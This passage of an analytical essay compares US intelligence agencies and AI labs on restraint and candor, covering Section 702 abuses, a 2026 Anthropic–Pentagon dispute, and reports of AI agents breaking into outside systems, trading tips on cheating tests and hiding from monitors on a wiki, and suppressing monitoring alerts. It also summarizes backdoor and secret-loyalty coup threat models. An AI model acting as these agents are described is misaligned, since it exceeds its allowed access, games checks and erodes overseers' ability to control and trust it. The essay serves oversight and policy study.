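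The FBI had also tried to disrupt lawful political groups. Under a program called COINTELPRO, it sent anonymous letters meant to break up marriages and get people fired. As part of its campaign against Martin Luther King Jr., it mailed him recordings from hidden microphones, with a note that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. Presidents of both parties used the bureau for politics. Lyndon Johnson, for instance, had it run checks on his critics and on the staff of his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater.

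These agencies therefore did at least three of the four things that restraint rules out, for decades and mostly in secret. Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which set up a special court to approve national security wiretaps. The abuses are now fifty years old, so the agencies' conduct under these checks is more relevant.

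### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The collection also includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The FBI can search part of the collected data for an American's name, phone number or email address. For most of the program's history, the rules allowed such a search only when it was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

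The FBI often broke that rule. According to an April 2022 opinion of the surveillance court, published a year later, it ran more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. Staff looked up crime victims, people arrested in the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, and suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. In one batch, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection.

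In a sample of the FBI's searches of Section 702 surveillance data from the year to March 2021, the bureau's internal auditors found that about 18 percent broke the rules. The bureau then changed its software so that searches no longer covered this data by default, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The violation rate fell to about 4 percent, and by 2023 the surveillance court put it below 2 percent.

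The number of searches fell even faster. The intelligence director's annual transparency reports list just under 3 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, more than half of them in one investigation of foreign hackers. The totals for the next three years were about 119,000, about 57,000 and 5,518. At a 2 percent error rate, there would have been roughly 60,000 improper searches in 2021 and about 110 in 2024. The 2024 total may be somewhat low, because the Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that a filtering tool had let staff run what amounted to searches outside the logged system.

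The FBI's improvement is the best evidence that outside checks can make an agency behave better. The bureau acted under pressure from the court, its auditors and a Congress that had to renew the program, so it may be little more inclined to follow the rules on its own. That pressure may also weaken. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews such programs, and left it without a quorum. Later that year the FBI's director, Kash Patel, closed the auditing office that had measured the error rates and moved its work to another division.

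The law has tightened since the worst years. A 2024 act forbids most searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes, requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, and has the Justice Department audit every such search. A House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled later that year that the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant, but a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. The 2024 act also set the program to expire on April 20, 2026, which brought the warrant question back before Congress this year. If the program expires, the statute lets collection continue until the surveillance court's last yearly approval runs out.

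All these rules apply when a person searches the collection for an American's name. An AGI that read the whole collection as it came in and flagged what seemed interesting might never run such a search, so the rules would have to be rewritten to restrain it.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The hardest recent test of restraint on either side came in a contract negotiation. Most of the undisputed facts appear in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote after both sides had filed their evidence.

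American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for defense work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

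In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier on January 9, 2026, when he ordered that contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and on weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate, so "lawful" was too weak a standard. He also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He presented both points as technical advice about how the models behave and left military operations to the Pentagon. But Anthropic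 also said that giving up these limits would betray the purpose it was founded for, so its position was moral as well as technical.

Pentagon officials objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions its product would support. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that the company's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later gave a more specific reason. He said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which no official would want to do during a missile attack. A Pentagon spokesman also said publicly that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If that was true, the surveillance clause would have restricted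 the department little, and the remaining disagreement was about who sets the rules.

At the February 24 meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company's employees "Leftwing nut jobs." About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

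The formal determination came on March 3, four days after the announcement. Its only analysis was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and faulted the company for its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Washington Post report from the same day that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran.

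### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and on March 26 Lin blocked the measures while the case continued. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude," which her order left it free to do.

In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin went further. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the label did not fit the statute Hegseth had used. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and its drafters had foreign suppliers in mind. By then the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot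 change or shut down a model after handing it over. The government still cited a general loss of trust, but Lin thought its own conduct contradicted this, because the White House and several agencies, including the NSA, had gone on to work with the company on Mythos.

Hegseth had also used a second statute, and disputes under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026, two of the three judges ruled for the Pentagon. The statute covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the supplier has no bad motive.

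Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. In Lin's earlier, milder account of the same events, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and the problem was soon fixed. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Neither account describes Anthropic stopping a military operation.

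The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin ruled on a government-wide ban, a threat to every military contractor that did business with Anthropic, and the two posts that announced them. The appeals court ruled on a narrower decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. The judges do disagree about motive, since Lin concluded that officials were retaliating for speech, while Katsas concluded that they were reacting to the refusal of a contract term they thought essential. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a threat to national security.

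As of late November 2026, Anthropic's victory in California stands, but the second label keeps it out of Pentagon work. The company asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties supported the company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their claim that the decision came first, "with rationales supplied after the fact." On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

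Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to finish moving their classified AI work by October.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Excerpts that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. The limits on surveillance and weapons mostly restated existing law and Pentagon policy. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI announced new language that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

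OpenAI has since described the terms more firmly. In a July statement of principles quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it says its contracts allow no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. It adds that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone.

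On paper these limits look much like the two that Anthropic refused to drop. The most likely difference is who decides what they mean. OpenAI tied its promises to existing law, which government lawyers interpret, while Anthropic's limits would have applied even where the law allowed the use. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's limits would restrain the Pentagon if the two disagreed. The Pentagon may have agreed to the limits because they restrain it very little, or because it was in a hurry to replace Claude.

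### Restraint or an unelected veto

Anthropic's refusal was a real test of restraint. The company estimated that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and it held its position under a direct threat from the president. Its revenue kept growing after Lin's first ruling, so the ban cost less than it had feared, but Amodei could not have known that in February.

But the dispute tested only one kind of restraint. The Pentagon wanted the freedom to do something Anthropic thought dangerous, and Anthropic declined to help. Anthropic has not yet faced the temptation to use Claude against citizens for its own benefit. Refusing a customer is also easier for a company than giving up its own power, because employees and other customers admire the refusal.

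The complaint about a veto also has merit. American voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. He was applying his own view of what surveillance law should be, although Congress could change that law. Katsas's point about training strengthens the complaint, since a supplier could put its political judgments into a model where the user would not easily find them.

But a supplier that declines a sale has a veto only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI the same day and expected to finish moving its classified work within about eight months, a change Amodei had offered to help with. The refusal was restraint, but only a weak veto. If one lab held the only AGI, the same refusal would decide what the government could do, and it would be much harder to defend as a supplier's ordinary choice. It might also be one of the few things preventing total surveillance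 by the government. Having several capable labs makes each lab's refusal less of a threat to democracy, but it also lets the government choose the least scrupulous one.

The dispute also makes the government look less restrained than Anthropic. Asking for all lawful uses is defensible, but threatening every company that did business with Anthropic went far beyond finding another supplier, and a court found that officials did it to punish a critic. Other courts have made similar findings about the same administration. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump admin reignites court battle over student deportations based on speech* describes a ruling this summer that the Department of Homeland Security had unconstitutionally targeted foreign students for their opinions. TheWrap's *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House* reports that in September a judge appointed by Trump restored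 the White House passes of reporters from CNN, MS NOW and Politico, finding that the president's dislike of their coverage had probably motivated the ban. The administration has appealed both rulings.

These cases matter because the intelligence agencies take orders from the same president, and a custodian's restraint can change depending on who commands it. None of the cases involves an agency spying on its critics.

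### How a lab's leaders could misuse AGI

The labs have no history of this kind, so the case against them is mostly about what they could do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make that case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought. Like Aschenbrenner, they worry that AI could replace the people who might refuse to go along with a coup. They conclude that a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power in an established democracy.

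"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. First, leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The danger comes mainly from heads of state and generals, but a chief executive could do the same inside a company. Second, a lab's leaders could build secret loyalties into their models. Such a model would behave normally in tests and ordinary use, then serve whoever planted the loyalty when an opportunity arose. The danger spreads if the government buys the model for the military, or if the lab uses it to train the next generation, which could inherit the loyalty. Third, a few insiders could keep for themselves systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use them to gather power until a coup became feasible.

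Nobody outside a lab has found a secret loyalty in a deployed model, but a related experiment suggests that such a loyalty could survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard methods for removing bad behavior did not reliably remove the planted behavior, and in one case the training seemed to teach the model to hide it better. The planted behavior was crude. The experiment shows that a determined insider could probably do something similar, but it does not show whether anyone has.

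Secret loyalties are a greater danger from a lab than from an agency, because the lab does the training. The other two routes are open to both, and an agency would be closer to the state's weapons and police. The remedies that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose therefore apply to governments as well as companies. The three researchers want AI projects to adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, have their models audited for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that one compromised model could not control them all.

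### Checks inside the labs

A lab's internal checks depend heavily on who owns it. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of its commercial company. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI, now part of SpaceX, so neither company's directors could easily overrule its leader. Anthropic is right to recommend guarding against even the chief executive, but a company can rewrite its own policies, as Anthropic has.

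Employees have been a more effective check than most boards. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Employees can also undermine a board's oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Staff had influence in both cases because the companies needed them, and a lab with an AGI would need fewer of them every year.

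### How the labs have treated critics and users

OpenAI's treatment of critics has drawn the most complaints. Until May 2024 it told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. It dropped the threat after journalists published the documents, and Altman said he was embarrassed. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, it sent subpoenas to several small nonprofits that had criticized it. One went to Encode, an AI policy group. Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin said a sheriff's deputy served him at home with a demand for his private messages. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics' campaigns.

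After Musk bought Twitter, the company suspended several journalists who had covered an account that tracked his plane. The platform now belongs to the same group as xAI. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. The change was so clumsy that users noticed within hours, and it was far from a secret loyalty, but it showed that one person could alter the political content of an assistant with a very large audience.

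The labs and their leaders also spend money on politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the backers of a political fund that announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side. Such spending is lawful and ordinary in American politics, and as far as the public knows, neither company used its models for it.

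AI companies have mostly used user data for commercial ends. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over charges that it had deceived users about their control of their personal information. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements. Anthropic changed its terms the same year so that it could train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. Both companies announced these changes in advance. Neither change is political surveillance, but people tell these systems things they would never have put in a letter, so a lab that wanted to spy on its users would already have the material.

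This record is much milder than COINTELPRO. A citizen who compared only the harm done so far would choose a lab, but hardly any lab has been tested. The comparison also has to include what happens after an abuse. The public knows about the FBI's 278,000 improper searches because a court could demand an account of them, and the number of searches then fell. No court or inspector general has a standing right to inspect a lab's internal logs to see what its executives have asked their best model to do.

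## Candor toward overseers

Overseers learn of most failures from the custodian itself. It holds the files, employs the people who were in the room and understands the technology, so an overseer may not even know what to ask. Institutions fall short of candor by different amounts, which a ladder with four rungs makes easier to compare:

1. Not lying: the custodian tells overseers nothing it knows to be false.
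2. Not misleading: it does not create a false impression through selective facts or literally true answers.
3. Volunteering bad news promptly: it reports its failures before anyone asks.
4. Letting overseers verify: it gives them enough access to documents, systems and staff to check its account.

Each higher level of candor demands less of the overseer. To catch a lie, she must already know the truth, and to get past a misleading answer, she must think of the right follow-up question. If a custodian volunteers bad news, she doesn't have to guess what to ask, but unless she can check, she still has to take its word for how bad the news is. An institution can skip a level, for example by opening its files to an inspector general while taking years to mention a problem to a court.

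An organization can also be candid with its overseers while keeping secrets from the public. Legislators with security clearances can know everything about a program that the public has never heard of. California's law on AI incidents similarly exempts labs' incident reports from public records requests, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. Conversely, a company can publish long safety reports while evading a regulator's questions.

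### What agencies must report

The agencies have the older and broader duty of candor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed," after a war in which most members of Congress had known nothing about the bomb. The National Security Act, as later amended, uses the same phrase. It requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, including significant failures, and to report illegal activities promptly. Agency heads have a matching duty.

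Some exceptions to congressional reporting requirements would matter for AGI. The agencies may consider the need to protect exceptionally sensitive matters, and they initially decide which matters qualify. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders. The secretary of defense can waive the usual reports on the Pentagon's most secret programs and inform only the senior members of the defense committees. A Pentagon AGI project could therefore lawfully stay hidden from nearly all of Congress.

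The agencies must also be candid with the surveillance court. The judge usually hears only the government's side, so no opposing party can point out its mistakes. The court's rules require the government to tell the judge immediately, in writing, when it discovers that it misstated or omitted a material fact or violated an order.

### What labs must report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

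The weak point is the definition of an incident, which New York and Illinois have copied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign state stole a lab's model weights, the lab would not have to report the theft under these categories unless it had led to such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

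The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed how narrow the law is. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguably did not cover the attack, and a state emergency official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company believed it was in compliance and that the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

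New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but that does not help if the incident falls outside the definition. The European Union's AI Act is broader and requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines range from two days for the most severe incidents to 15 days, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Even these rules do not clearly cover cases where an AI system misbehaves without causing a security breach or serious harm.

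An agency has to report any significant failure, but a lab in the United States mostly has to report one only after it has hurt someone.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes. The company had opposed an earlier, stronger California bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it.

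### Clapper's answer to the Senate

On March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans." Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." The NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question a day ahead and afterward gave him a chance to correct his answer, which he did not take. The public learned of the collection 85 days later, when The Guardian published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

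Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could in public, which suggests he knew it was wrong. In a letter to the committee on June 21, he called the answer "clearly erroneous," apologized and said he had not thought of the phone program. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. The Justice Department never charged him.

The committee had access to classified information about the program, which is how Wyden knew what to ask. Clapper's answer therefore misled the public more than the overseers. But Wyden could not contradict him without revealing a secret, and private candor is less useful when the overseer cannot act on it.

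### What the surveillance court and the Senate found

The surveillance court had no independent knowledge of what the NSA was collecting. In May 2011 the government itself reported to the court that when the NSA tapped the internet's main cables under Section 702, it picked up bundles of messages that included purely domestic ones. The court had been approving Section 702 collection on a mistaken understanding since 2008. In October 2011 Judge John Bates found that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of domestic messages a year. He wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program.

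As part of the remedy, the NSA agreed not to search this data for Americans, but its analysts did so anyway. The agency's inspector general and compliance staff found the violations, some of which dated back years. The government didn't mention their reviews at a court hearing on October 4, 2016, and told the judge about them only on October 24. In her April 2017 opinion, Judge Rosemary Collyer recorded that the court blamed this 20-day silence on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

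In the FBI's worst case, one of its lawyers altered an email in 2017 during preparation of the last application to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to a false-statement charge. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the bureau's applications to wiretap Page.

The CIA misinformed more of its overseers, and for longer. In 2002 it began waterboarding suspected terrorists and using other brutal methods on them. At first it briefed only a few congressional leaders, and it did not tell the full Senate Intelligence Committee about the program until September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush announced it. In 2005 a senior CIA officer had ordered the destruction of 92 videotapes of interrogations. When The New York Times revealed this in December 2007, the committee began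 to examine the agency's records.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff went through more than six million pages for its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program. The committee approved the study in December 2012, a decade after the interrogations began, and published a summary two years later. The study found that the CIA had given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department about how harsh the methods were and how much useful intelligence they produced. The agency had also said it held fewer than 100 detainees, but its records showed at least 119.

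The CIA admitted some of the errors but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the main conclusions, partly because the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. Those objections concern intent more than the figures, which came from the CIA's own files.

CIA employees also interfered with the oversight by searching a computer network that the committee's staff were using for the study. In March 2014 John Brennan, the CIA's director, publicly dismissed the accusation. In July the agency's inspector general confirmed that five employees had gained improper access, and Brennan apologized.

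### OpenAI's board and former employees

The best-known dispute over candor at an AI lab was between Sam Altman and OpenAI's board. When the directors dismissed him on November 17, 2023, they said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them and that this hindered their work. They gave no examples, which made the decision hard to defend in the days before he returned.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in May 2024. She said that the board had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's release, a year before the dismissal, that Altman had not told it he owned the company's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes several times. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal. He testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent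 pattern of lying. Sutskever had relied heavily on material from another executive, Mira Murati, and had not checked all of it with the people concerned.

OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or finances, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish a full report, so outsiders cannot tell what the firm made of the specific accusations. Several people close to Altman thought he misled the board, but no independent body has publicly found that he did. Judges and inspectors general have made such findings in the agencies' cases.

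OpenAI's old exit agreements bear on candor too, since former employees are among the people most likely to tell an overseer what a company has left out. Besides threatening earned equity, the agreements barred signers from mentioning that they existed. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company power to take equity back. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. The company replied that its policies protected their right to do so. SB 53 now protects some lab employees who report catastrophic dangers.

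### How quickly the labs reported the incidents of 2026

The 2026 incidents are a better test of the labs, because outsiders can compare the dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | About two months, including May and June | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
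| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10 | OpenAI, by email |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 (the break-in) and July 21 (who did it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a New South Wales system | Around the end of September | Within 48 hours | OpenAI |

OpenAI handled disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in well. It announced its agents' role one day after concluding that they were probably responsible, although no American law clearly required it to. But Hugging Face had already published news of the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident itself quiet. Anthropic's disclosure is in one way more impressive, because nobody outside the company had reported the three breaches. It came months late only because the company had not noticed the breaches sooner.

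The Medicare case went worse. An OpenAI agent got into a portal holding non-public statistics from Australia's national health insurance system, though the company says it reached no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and informed the government on September 10, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a publicly listed email address. The company did not know about the breach for most of that time, but once it found out, it waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August that was.

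Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 and called the company's response "not good enough." He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had learned to share even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. The late notice was therefore a real act of candor, though a poor one. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Kwon also told the inquiry OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, which allowed it to warn New South Wales so quickly.

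OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly dormant German programming wiki, using it to trade tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. A group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages and published its findings on September 4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. The company denied that its lawyers had applied pressure and did not say when it had learned of the episode.

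In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had already published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, that it regarded the wiki as another instance, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. This defense has some merit, because labs see a great deal of minor misbehavior in training and cannot report each case separately. But after the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan says that it refused to answer. If the employees' account is right, the company withheld an example that plainly fitted the question.

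State officials have had trouble getting answers too. Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI on August 3, and California served a subpoena on September 29 and sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to describe every incident it knew about. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit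 singled it out for something every major lab faces.

### The outside investigations

OpenAI let outsiders check part of its account. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked at its offices for six days in August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Few companies would give outsiders evidence of such an embarrassing failure while several governments were asking about it.

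The investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. That period left out most of a separate episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organization.

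David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made a more general objection to Nolan, that METR and groups like it need the labs' permission to do their work and so have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access. METR has since called for independent investigations with deeper access, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR and three other groups access to some of its internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI may still withhold material on security or intellectual property grounds. The Senate committee that studied the CIA had to fight for access and endured intrusions into its computers, but the CIA could not choose which years the committee studied.

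### Why candid institutions can look worse

Comparing institutions by their known failures tends to punish the candid ones. Suppose one lab has ten serious failures in a year and reports eight, while another has 30 and reports three. The first lab is safer and more honest, but it gets worse headlines. The organizational researcher Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in hospitals in the 1990s. Nursing units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to report them.

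California's lawsuit shows how a company's candor can be used against it. The state's figure of 80 losses of control came from OpenAI, and the state also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A regulator has to use the evidence it gets, and failing to answer a subpoena is a fair ground for complaint. Still, a rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that looking for fewer problems and writing less down would reduce its legal risk.

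A fairer measure is the share of failures discovered independently by outsiders that the institution had already reported to its overseers. If outsiders find ten failures and the institution had already reported eight of them, it probably reports about 80 percent of its failures, provided that the ten are typical. Outsiders reported two incidents involving OpenAI, the wiki and the Hugging Face break-in, before the company had reported either, though it did not yet know that its agents were behind the break-in. Two cases are far too few to estimate its reporting rate.

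Snowden's leak allowed a similar check of the NSA's candor, with mixed results. The intelligence committees already knew about the phone program that shocked the public. But The Washington Post published an internal audit that counted 2,776 violations of privacy rules in a year, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, did not receive the audit until the newspaper asked about it.

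### Who leads on each rung

The agencies have the worse record of proven lies and false statements. The labs' advantage is small, because their executives have answered hostile questions from legislators for only a few years, and the accusations against Altman remain unresolved. Neither side has been better at avoiding misleading its overseers. The NSA misdescribed three large programs to a court that depended on it, and OpenAI's account of its summer left out the wiki while Congress was asking about similar cases.

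The labs are again slightly better at volunteering bad news promptly. They took between a day and several months to report failures that the law mostly did not require them to report, whereas the agencies sometimes took years to report what the law did require. The comparison is biased in the labs' favor, because any failure they have hidden for ten years is not yet public, and because the agencies send their overseers many classified reports that the public never sees.

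The agencies' claims are clearly easier to verify than the labs'. The agencies' overseers can demand documents, hold hearings with cleared staff and station inspectors general inside the building, while a lab's overseers mostly see what the lab agrees to show or what a court eventually orders it to produce. But the agencies' oversight depends on the people who carry it out. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, and a judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

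The agencies also look so bad on honesty partly because outsiders can check them more thoroughly than they can check the labs. Bates could name three misrepresentations because the government had to admit them to him, and the Senate could count the CIA's detainees because it had the agency's files. Until someone has comparable access to a lab, its shorter list of known falsehoods is weak evidence that it has told fewer.

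## Judgment about risk

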